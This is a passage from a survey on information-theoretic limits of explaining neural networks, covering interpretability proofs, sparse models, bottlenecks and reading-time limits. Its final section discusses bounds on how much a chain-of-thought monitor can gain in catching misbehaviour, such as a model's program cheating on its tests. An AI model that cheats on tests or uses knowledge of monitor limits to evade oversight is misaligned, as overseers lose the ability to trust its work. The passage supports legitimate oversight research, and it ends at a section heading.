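Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that unrestricted capability allows unlimited complexity, while people can understand explanations only up to some number of bits. Once a model's complexity is far enough above that number, any readable explanation supposedly has more than negligible error.

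The last step does not follow. The minimum error that Rao proved does not grow with the gap in complexity, and in the password example the gap can be arbitrarily large while the rule is wrong on only one input. The first step is also doubtful, because capability doesn't require complexity. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every continuation, though it would take an impractically long time.

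If a law sets both a maximum length and a maximum error for explanations, some models will have no explanation that meets both limits. A counting argument proves this, because there are too few short programs to approximate every possible model within the allowed error. A table of random values is the clearest example of a model that has no short explanation. No one could comply with a law that required a short, perfectly accurate substitute for every possible model.

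Showing that an actual law is impossible to satisfy for an actual model is much harder, because it requires a lower bound on κ(δ), and compressing files gives only upper bounds. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself, because it requires high-risk systems to produce output that users can interpret while remaining accurate. But a user can interpret an output without having a short program that reproduces the whole model. Rao also advises regulators to state how much error an explanation may have, on which inputs and for what purpose, and this practical advice is sounder than the theorem.

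### Explaining a single decision

Many explanations cover only one decision, such as why a bank's model approved a particular applicant. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for the smallest part of an input that is enough to keep the output nearly the same. They choose a set S of the input's components, keep those fixed, and fill in the rest at random to get a new input y. If Φ is the classifier's score and x the original input, the distortion is

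D(S) = the average of ½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))².

The rate is the number of components kept, not a number of bits. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of components that keeps the distortion D(S) within a given limit.

Suppose the bank's model approves anyone who has a steady income and either savings or a guarantor. An applicant has all three. Any property not fixed is filled in at random and is present half the time. With nothing fixed, the model approves 37.5% of the random applicants, so the distortion is 0.31. Fixing the income raises approvals to 75% and lowers the distortion to 0.125. Fixing income and savings lowers it to zero. The two-part explanation is therefore "steady income and savings", although "steady income and a guarantor" also gives zero distortion.

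#### How hard the smallest set is to find

With three properties, you can try every set. In general the problem is extremely hard. For yes-or-no inputs, Macdonald and colleagues consider whether some set of at most k components keeps the output unchanged with probability at least δ. For any δ from one half up to but not including 1, this question is NP^PP-complete. For problems in the class NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here even the check is hard, because it means finding out what share of an enormous number of fillings leaves the output unchanged. (PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of such cases give "yes".)

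Approximating the answer is also NP-hard. For a model with d components, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. Keeping all the components is always within a factor of d, so fast algorithms can't guarantee much better than that.

The proof starts with a logical formula and builds a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if a long list of extra inputs are all 1. If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing a fairly small set of inputs keeps the output at 1. Otherwise, keeping it at 1 requires fixing nearly all the extra inputs. An algorithm that could tell whether the required set is small or large would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent these classifiers, but training wouldn't normally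 produce them, so explanations of trained networks may be easier to find.

#### A practical version

In practice, Macdonald and colleagues give each component a score between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it, and penalise the sum of the scores. They estimate the distortion by passing an approximate mean and variance through the network. For a handwritten six, the method highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes it from a zero or an eight.

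They compared it with seven established methods by starting from random images, restoring the pixels each method ranked highest, and measuring how quickly the classifier's score recovered. On handwritten digits, their method's distortion fell fastest. On colour photographs, their method did best when few pixels were restored, but not at every rate. The test favours their method somewhat, because it measures nearly the same quantity that the method minimises. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to any differentiable model and applied it to audio and simulations of cities.

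The result depends on how the missing parts are filled in. A photograph with most of its pixels randomised is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network's response may not reflect how it processes real photographs. A list of the pixels that mattered also doesn't explain how the network used them.

### The query channel

LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used explanation methods, also hide random parts of an input. They record how the model responds to each masked version and fit a weighted sum to the responses, with the weights serving as the explanation. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this process as communication over a noisy channel, in which the unknown explanation is the message and each response carries a little information about it. Unlike Rao, who asks whether a simple explanation exists, Karakaya and Ercetin ask whether masking can find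 it.

Suppose exactly k of d features matter. Naming them takes H bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of ways to choose k features from d. With T queries, the rate is

R = H/T bits per query.

The capacity C is the most information that one response can carry about the weights, on average, under any way of choosing masks. Karakaya and Ercetin argue that if R is above C, any algorithm's chance of naming the wrong features approaches 1 as the problem grows, and that if R is below C, an exhaustive search succeeds.

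In the main experiment, 2 of 12 features mattered. There are 66 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes about 6 bits. Exhaustive search went from failure to success near the number of queries where the estimated information reached 6 bits. Lasso, the kind of regression LIME uses, needed more queries, and ordinary least squares, which resembles KernelSHAP's method, needed the most. So over a range of query counts, the responses contain enough information to identify the pair, but the usual algorithms can't extract it.

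However, the stated capacity counts information about how strong the features are as well as which features matter, so it is not the sharp boundary it was described as. If a query hides nothing, the response in this experiment gives about 3.8 bits of information about the sum of the two strengths and none about which pair is responsible. Even someone who knew both strengths could learn at most 2 bits about the pair from one response, because each feature is either hidden or visible, which allows only four possible results. Rates between 2 and 3.8 bits per query are therefore below the stated capacity but still too high for any search to succeed. The impossibility result above capacity still holds.

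The capacity also depends on noise. An ordinary network always gives the same response to the same input, so Karakaya and Ercetin treat the part of its behaviour that a weighted sum can't capture as if it were Gaussian noise. This is convenient, but the real departures have structure that a better method might exploit.

They use the theory to explain why masking works badly when an image is divided into too many regions. Their test used 300 queries on a photograph of an astronaut, and the "model" was a simple formula that added up the brightness of the face. The recovered explanation matched the truth well for a small number of regions, less well as the number approached 150, and very poorly near 300. The collapse also has a simpler explanation, since a regression that fits a weight for every region becomes unreliable when it has as many unknowns as observations. If ten regions matter, going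 from 150 regions to 300 raises H only from about 50 bits to 60, a small increase when spread over 300 queries.

### Compact proofs

The length of a particular proof, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, can be computed. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network is right on at least a certain percentage of inputs. They then measure the proof's length and how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends this as a way to score the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any method.

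The proof consists of a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates a network's accuracy, whatever the weights, and a record of running that program on one network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so counting the arithmetic operations in the run gives an estimate of that length. The program assumes the worst possible behavior from any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, so a wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but still true.

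Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, can be checked. Each network had one attention head, a component that sets how much the network draws on each number in the input. Raising a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, and the head then copied whatever it attended to.

The table gives the average results for some of their 102 proof strategies. The networks' true accuracy was 99.92%.

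| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic: use the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

This resembles a rate-distortion trade-off, with proof length as the rate and lost certainty as the distortion. The networks perform equally well throughout, and only the guarantee changes.

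#### How understanding shortens a proof

The cubic proof relies on attention taking a weighted average of its inputs. This means that if the network is right on every sequence containing only the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix several others. Position in the sequence has little effect, so the proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every order. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

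The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. The attention a number receives hardly depends on the last number in the sequence, so a proof can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for the group. The grid of attention scores is also close to rank one, meaning that a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all of it. A proof can use that pattern and bound the rest with little computation.

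Among proofs of similar length, those whose explanation fit the network better gave tighter guarantees. For example, proofs that approximated the attention scores as rank one gave tighter guarantees for networks whose scores were closer to rank one. Proofs that left fewer dimensions of the network's behaviour unexplained also tended to be shorter.

The main obstacle was small errors with no known structure. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the errors were small, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up instead of cancelling. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel out in a network. If so, a network could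 be well understood and still have no compact proof.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, proof length has the weakness of measuring a computer's work rather than a reader's. Trying every input takes no understanding, and a person might follow that proof more easily than a shorter one full of matrix bounds. The method's advantage is that it gives a checkable measure of how much of the network's performance an explanation accounts for.

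### Proofs for other and larger models

These first proofs covered networks with only attention. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the ReLU layers of networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Earlier explanations had left these layers as a black box. The layers turned out to approximate an integral by adding up many small pieces.

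*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of how a small network combines permutations (reorderings of, say, five objects). Two earlier papers had given different explanations, and neither yielded a useful guarantee. Proofs based on a new explanation, which drew on both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it took to try every input. For the other 55%, presumably either the explanation was missing something or the bounds were too loose.

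Nobody has produced a compact proof of this kind for a whole language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) came closest to that scale by changing the model. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with components that are easier to analyse, then removed its normalisation layers and replaced some attention heads with short programs. In the resulting model, a circuit of three connections chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. A solver verified that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to the final activations don't alter the choice.

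The guarantee applies to the rebuilt model and those prompts. For a nearly identical task, choosing the right closing bracket, the only circuit that matched exactly used all 144 attention heads, so it simplified the model very little.

Other researchers have proved narrower properties of the tools used to explain language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied SAEs and transcoders for five open models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed many of the 20 most active latents. On average, the latents in the top 20 both before and after the replacement made up between 0.37 and 0.79 of all those in either top 20, depending on the model and tool. They then calculated certified limits on how far an SAE's reconstruction can differ from a layer's activations within a region around an input. In GPT-2, the errors were larger in later layers, and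 direct attacks confirmed that this was not just because the certified limits were loose.

Training an SAE to be easier to verify reduced the certified error by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer and left fewer latents active, but only two or three of the top 20 latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. The model's own sensitivity may be part of the reason, since 21% of the one-word changes altered its next-word prediction. The verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through a whole model, so each guarantee covers a single layer.

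*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a discovery method finds will stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset, but a circuit that passes this test could still be a poor explanation.

Another response to accumulating worst cases, as Gross and colleagues suggested, is to accept a good estimate instead of a proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running inputs through it. They track the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer and assume that what they leave out is typical rather than as harmful as possible. For a network of width n and fixed depth, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor of order n when the target error is sufficiently small.

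In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes had less than a hundredth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of computation. Its advantage grew for rarer events, which sampling seldom encounters. But the theory assumes random weights and bounds only the average error over such networks, so it gives no guarantee for any particular trained network.

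## The cost measured in models trained to be readable

Gross and colleagues suspected that the small errors inside a trained network often cancel out in ways that have no short, readable explanation. If so, there is a limit to how much explanations of a finished network can improve, and developers may have to train networks that are simpler inside. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this interpretability by design. Requiring readability changes the network itself, so it predicts less well or needs more computation.

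### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few channels of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that all the layers share, whereas in an ordinary transformer it can read from and write to every channel. This makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many channels, as happens in superposition.

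After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

They measured capability by pretraining loss. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or channels, and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. An optimiser deleted as many nodes as it could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Deleting a node meant freezing it at its average value over the pretraining data, a method called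 mean ablation. The interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the tasks.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model. Deleting only a circuit's nodes ruined performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

In a model of fixed total size, greater sparsity gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model improved the whole frontier between loss and circuit size. With the same number of nonzero weights, a wider model had both a lower loss and smaller circuits. But Gao and colleagues have not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

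The 16-fold comparison is between models with equal loss, so the sparse model predicts as well as the dense one. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability.

A sparse model may not have a short description in bits either, because the description has to record which weights are nonzero as well as their values. Recording which weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 bits per nonzero weight if 1 weight in 10 is nonzero, and about 11.4 bits if 1 in 1,000 is. Widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights therefore lengthens its description, even as its circuits shrink.

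Another measure of readability gave the opposite result, so even the direction of the trade-off can depend on how readability is defined. Nodes are easier to explain if they are simply on or off, so Gao and colleagues tested how well circuits worked when each node could take only two values. For a given total size, circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this restriction better, though the results were noisy.

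### A circuit for closing strings

One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head looks back from the end of the string. The detector's signal tells it which earlier token to attend to, and it copies the other neuron's signal from there. A positive signal favours a double closing mark, and a negative signal favours a single one.

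This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the model. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning throughout the pretraining data.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar capability. Correctly predicting how a model handles new inputs is better evidence of understanding it than finding a circuit with few edges.

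This circuit was harder to isolate because its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time.

### Whether the small circuits are real

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

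Drori then showed that pruning can find a circuit for something the model does not do. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to choose the correct word more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

Pruning can also misrepresent how a model does a real task. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The full model was right on 89% of prompts when the names had different genders and 81% when they had the same gender. Drori pruned it using only prompts with different genders, where a circuit can get the right answer by outputting the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. Many of the pruned circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong, so they can't work the same way as the full model.

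Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero, and thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have been much larger. The problem is with the pruning, not necessarily with sparse training. A stricter test would probably enlarge the circuits of both sparse and dense models, but nobody has checked whether the 16-fold difference would remain.

### Interpreting one weight at a time

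Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by asking when each weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model read the most affected passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for predicting those places from nearby tokens. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from".

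A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. The rule can apply to at most half of the text. To count as robust, it must also pass on average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
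| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights sampled. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which does not match the robust rates. The comparison between Drori's two models is the fairest because they have the same architecture.

Most nonzero weights failed the robust test even in the sparse models, so sparsity helps mainly by leaving fewer weights to explain. For every 1,000 weights in Drori's dense model, the sparse one has about 20. If the sampled rates hold across both models, about 18 of those 20 lack a robust rule, compared with 985 of the 1,000 in the dense model.

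A weight that passes the test may still be poorly understood, because its rule specifies when the weight matters but not what it does. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight would fail if its role was clear but depended on meaning or distant text. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the four models' pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change their order.

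### Cheaper ways to make a model sparse

In a comment titled *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers says training has "a terrible cost", which the team accepted because the resulting circuits were so clean. Later work tries to avoid it by starting from an already trained model.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones. The intermediate units this creates each connect to a few inputs and a few outputs. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90, and adjusting the values of the nonzero weights reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45.

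The conversion used 20.6 million tokens of text, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used to train the sparse model. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks, and the converted model's were better on two others.

Anyone who already has a dense model gets this saving, but the count excludes the text used to train GPT-2. Roughly one in three of the converted model's weights was nonzero (about 68% sparsity), so the result does not show that conversion would work when only one in 1,000 is nonzero, the level at which Gao and colleagues found their clearest circuits.

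Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention, rather than the weights, sparse. They minimised the number of connections between tokens while holding the loss at a chosen target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention connections at a target loss of 3.50, compared with the original model's loss of 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% at a target of 2.29, compared with 2.25. Circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges.

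This is a very small loss in performance for a model much larger than any of Gao and colleagues', but the gain in readability is more limited. Sparse attention shows which tokens exchange information, while the weights that determine what they exchange are as dense as before.

### Limiting the information a model can use

Edges and nonzero weights are not bits. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, limit information directly with a distributed information bottleneck. An ordinary bottleneck compresses the whole input at once, so a reader can't tell which part of the input a piece of information came from. The distributed version compresses each input feature separately, and a neural network of any complexity then combines the results. Training minimises

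prediction error + β × (the sum of the features' information costs).

Here β multiplies the information, unlike in the earlier bottleneck formula, so a higher β means a tighter limit. Each feature's encoder adds noise, and the information cost measures how far its noisy output departs from a fixed Gaussian. On average, this cost is at least the mutual information between the feature and its compressed version. Raising β gradually during a single training run produces a series of models, from one with unrestricted information about the features to one with none.

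Murphy and Bassett used this to predict bicycle rentals from 12 facts about the date, time and weather. The table shows what the model could distinguish at each budget.

| Total budget | Main distinctions available to the model |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Commuting hours, the middle of the night and other times; roughly, hot and cold |
| 4 bits | Also working days and days off, and morning and evening commutes |
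| 8 to 16 bits | Nearly all the detail about the hour, finer temperatures, and winter and other seasons |

With 4 bits, the bottleneck model's typical error (root mean square) was about 100 rentals, roughly the same as for an additive model that could use every feature at full precision. An additive model adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it can't represent a rush hour that happens only on working days. With no effective limit on information, the bottleneck model's error was 38 rentals.

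Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that a reader of the 4-bit model can see which distinctions in the input reach the network, but not how the network turns them into a prediction. The budget limits the information that enters the network but does not simplify the network itself. The codes are also noisy and can leave two values only partly distinguishable, so 4 bits do not necessarily correspond to a table of 16 cases.

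#### A price on attention

In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) added a noisy bottleneck to the output of each of the 36 attention heads in a small vision transformer and penalized the information that passed through. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and attention is the only way for information to pass from one patch to another. The model's task was to sort photographs into 100 classes.

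The paper gives the cost in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The per-image figures assume the standard 196 patches. The accuracies at the two intermediate budgets are approximate.

| Attention budget per patch | Per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (attention removed) | 0 bits | 69.2% |
| 0.14 bits | 28 bits | 70–71% |
| 1.4 bits | 280 bits | 72–73% |
| Unrestricted (ordinary model) | No limit | 78.2% |

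Over much of the range, each tenfold increase in the information budget raised accuracy by a roughly constant number of percentage points. As on a rate-distortion curve, the first bits helped the most. With the bottlenecks in place but no penalty on information, accuracy was up to about 1 point below the ordinary model's, so some of the gap comes from the bottlenecks themselves rather than from the limit on information.

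Under the strongest penalty, only one attention head stayed active, and it appeared to indicate when a patch resembled others in the image. To test this, Murphy pasted copies of a patch elsewhere in the image. The head's signal grew stronger as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64. Models trained from two other random starting points developed a similar head.

As the penalty on information fell, the number of active heads rose to 4, then 14, and eventually all 36, and their roles became harder to identify. The models that Murphy could explain in detail are therefore far less accurate than the ordinary model. Even in those models, only the communication between patches is simple. The processing within each patch has no information limit and accounts for most of the accuracy.

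### The argument that readability costs nothing

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate. In a 2019 article, she urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She argued that simple models often do as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure. In one example from criminal justice, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score.

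Rudin and colleagues also give a general reason to expect this. Many different models often predict a dataset almost equally well, and the larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one.

Murphy and Bassett's comparison of methods on five tabular datasets gives some support. The table shows the best result for additive models, additive models that also allow interactions between pairs of features, and unrestricted models.

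| Dataset | Measure | Additive | With pairs | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | Error (lower is better) | 99.9 | 49.8 | 36.2 |
| Wine | Error (lower is better) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| MIMIC-II (hospital) | AUC (higher is better) | 83.2% | 84.6% | 84.9% |
| MIMIC-III (hospital) | AUC (higher is better) | 81.7% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| Microsoft | Error (lower is better) | 0.582 | 0.562 | 0.557 |

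AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. On the hospital data, additive models that allowed pairs of features came within a percentage point of the best unrestricted model, and for MIMIC-II the difference was well within the uncertainty. On bicycle rentals, the additive model's error was almost three times that of the best unrestricted model, and allowing pairs removed most of the excess. But pairs make a model harder to read, since 12 features form 66 pairs.

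If a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one on some dataset, a developer can't use accuracy to justify the opaque model there. The readable model may still take more work to find, because searching for the best short list of rules can be computationally hard. Readable models can't match opaque ones on every possible task, as the earlier case of a random table shows, but Rudin's claim is about the tasks people usually face.

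The evidence is much weaker for images and text, whose pixels and tokens mean little on their own. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with learned examples, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. But in the bird tests by Galliamov and colleagues, the best concept bottleneck model was 14 percentage points less accurate than a network with no concept requirement. Nobody has found a simple model that performs nearly as well as a general-purpose language model.

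### Whether these curves are rate-distortion functions

The curves in these experiments show the best models that current training methods have found, not a proven limit like a rate-distortion function. They are therefore upper bounds on the efficiency a model must lose to be readable, and better methods could lower them.

A wide model can copy a narrow one by leaving its extra weights at zero, so extra width can't make the best possible frontier worse. Experiments by Gao and colleagues show that training can turn the extra width into an improvement.

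Much of the measured extra compute that sparse models need comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense blocks do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip does about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect sparse models to remain at some disadvantage on any chip, because connecting arbitrary pairs of numbers takes up extra space.

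Training methods account for another part of the inefficiency. Many neurons in the sparse models never become useful, the method for choosing which weights to keep is crude, and training has to begin with a dense model. Gao and colleagues think all of this could improve.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, reports that circuits built from the feed-forward neurons of dense models are as sparse as those built from SAE latents. If so, better ways of reading dense models may provide some of the benefit of sparse training without its drawbacks.

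The distributed bottleneck comes closest to a true rate-distortion problem. For any dataset, when each feature is compressed separately, some minimum amount of information is needed to keep the error within a given limit. The measured curve lies above this minimum because training is imperfect and because the measure of information used overstates the mutual information. Murphy's attention budget is harder to interpret in this way. It adds up the information measured at 36 bottlenecks, so it may count the same information more than once if several heads carry it.

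The curves for weight-sparse models relate circuit edges to loss, and neither is a rate in bits. The upper limit they give applies only to the loss needed to get small pruned circuits. If a faithful account of the same behaviour needs more edges, as Drori's results suggest it sometimes does, a model that an overseer could understand might have a higher loss than these curves indicate.

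## Whether the cost can be quantified for oversight

Experiments on readable models measure what the developer gives up to make a model readable. The overseer also has limited resources, and reading time is the easiest of these to estimate.

### A year of reading

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) estimates that someone who read English non-stop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits. A model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, has 16 billion bits of weights, which would take about four years to read at that rate. The weights and code describe the model perfectly, but no one could use them as an explanation.

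The estimate assumes 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, which gives about 575 million characters a year. The figure of 4 billion bits requires 7 bits per character, as in ASCII text.

English is much more predictable than that. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) explain that Shannon estimated the information in printed English at about 1 bit per letter, and that language models later confirmed this. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits. At 1 bit per character, a year of reading conveys about 0.6 billion bits, so conveying the weights would take about 28 years.

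The figure of 1 bit per character is probably lower for long documents. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that models become nearly certain of a growing share of characters as the preceding text gets longer, whereas Shannon's results suggested that the figure levels off after about 100 characters of context.

These sums show little more than that nobody can read a model's weights. The revised one unfairly compares compressed English with uncompressed weights. It also assumes that people could read weights as fast as prose, which they read quickly because they can predict most of it. Reading is also different from remembering. Suzuki and Wang cite the world record for reciting pi from memory, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. Above all, the length of the weights does not determine how long a useful explanation has to be.

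The reading rate is more informative when applied to explanations researchers have produced. At 1 bit per character, a reader takes in about 18 bits a second. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that an SAE uses 1,405 bits to describe one token at one layer of GPT-2. Even at the speed of prose, reading that description would take more than a minute, and reading the descriptions for a 1,000-token answer would take about 21 hours. The reader would first have to learn what 25,000 latents mean. People could check only a tiny sample of a model's behaviour this way, so software would have to do most of the reading.

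### Completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang use the reading limit to interpret a theorem, and conclude that if a model performs well in a complex environment, a completely faithful explanation of it can't be short enough to read. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output, to any precision.

For a prompt x and a correct output y, their inequality is roughly

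length of explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x).

Here Q(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. (The full version has a constant and a logarithmic term.) Someone with the explanation can calculate Q and design a code in which y takes about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits. The explanation and the coded output together describe y, so their combined length can't be less than C(y|x). If the model predicts y well, the code for y is short, so the explanation must make up most of that length.

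The bound is much weaker than it sounds, because a program can always produce y by printing it, so C(y|x) is never much more than the length of y. The theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the model's output, which for a 500-word answer is about two minutes' reading. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to explanations of the whole model, which must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single prompt, but this bound is still no greater than the length of the longest output. The theorem doesn't prove that a complete explanation of a large model has to be far longer, although it probably does.

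Suzuki and Wang sensibly advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. They leave open how long an explanation has to be if it is only partly faithful, as an overseer's will be.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) work out how informative the reasoning must be for this check to help.

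Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the final output. Y is a property of the output that the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The uplift δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

I(Y;Z|X) is the average information, in nats, that the reasoning gives about Y to someone who has already read the prompt. Raising a monitor's accuracy from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.3, requires at least 0.3²/2 = 0.045 nats, or 0.065 bits.

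The proof starts from the fact that an ideal monitor always gives the most probable answer, so its accuracy is the average probability of that answer. Reading the reasoning changes the probabilities, and the highest can't rise by more than the total size of the changes. Pinsker's inequality limits that total in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, which averages to I(Y;Z|X).

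Probabilities add up to 1, so when one rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. The highest can therefore rise by at most half the sum of the absolute changes. This tightens the bound to √(I/2), so a gain of 0.3 needs at least 0.18 nats, four times the previous minimum.

Anwar and colleagues also derive a minimum from Fano's inequality, which relates the accuracy of a guess to the uncertainty that remains. The table compares the three for a property that is equally likely to be yes or no given only the prompt.

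| Target accuracy | Minimum from √(2I) | Minimum from √(I/2) | Minimum from Fano's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 0.06 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 0.12 bits | 0.46 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.17 bits | 0.69 bits | 0.92 bits |

The Fano figures are appropriate here because reasoning that indicates the wrong answer at random 10% of the time carries exactly the minimum information that Fano's inequality requires for 90% accuracy, about 0.53 bits. Reaching 99% accuracy takes about 70% more information than reaching 90%.

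#### Why the information is not enough

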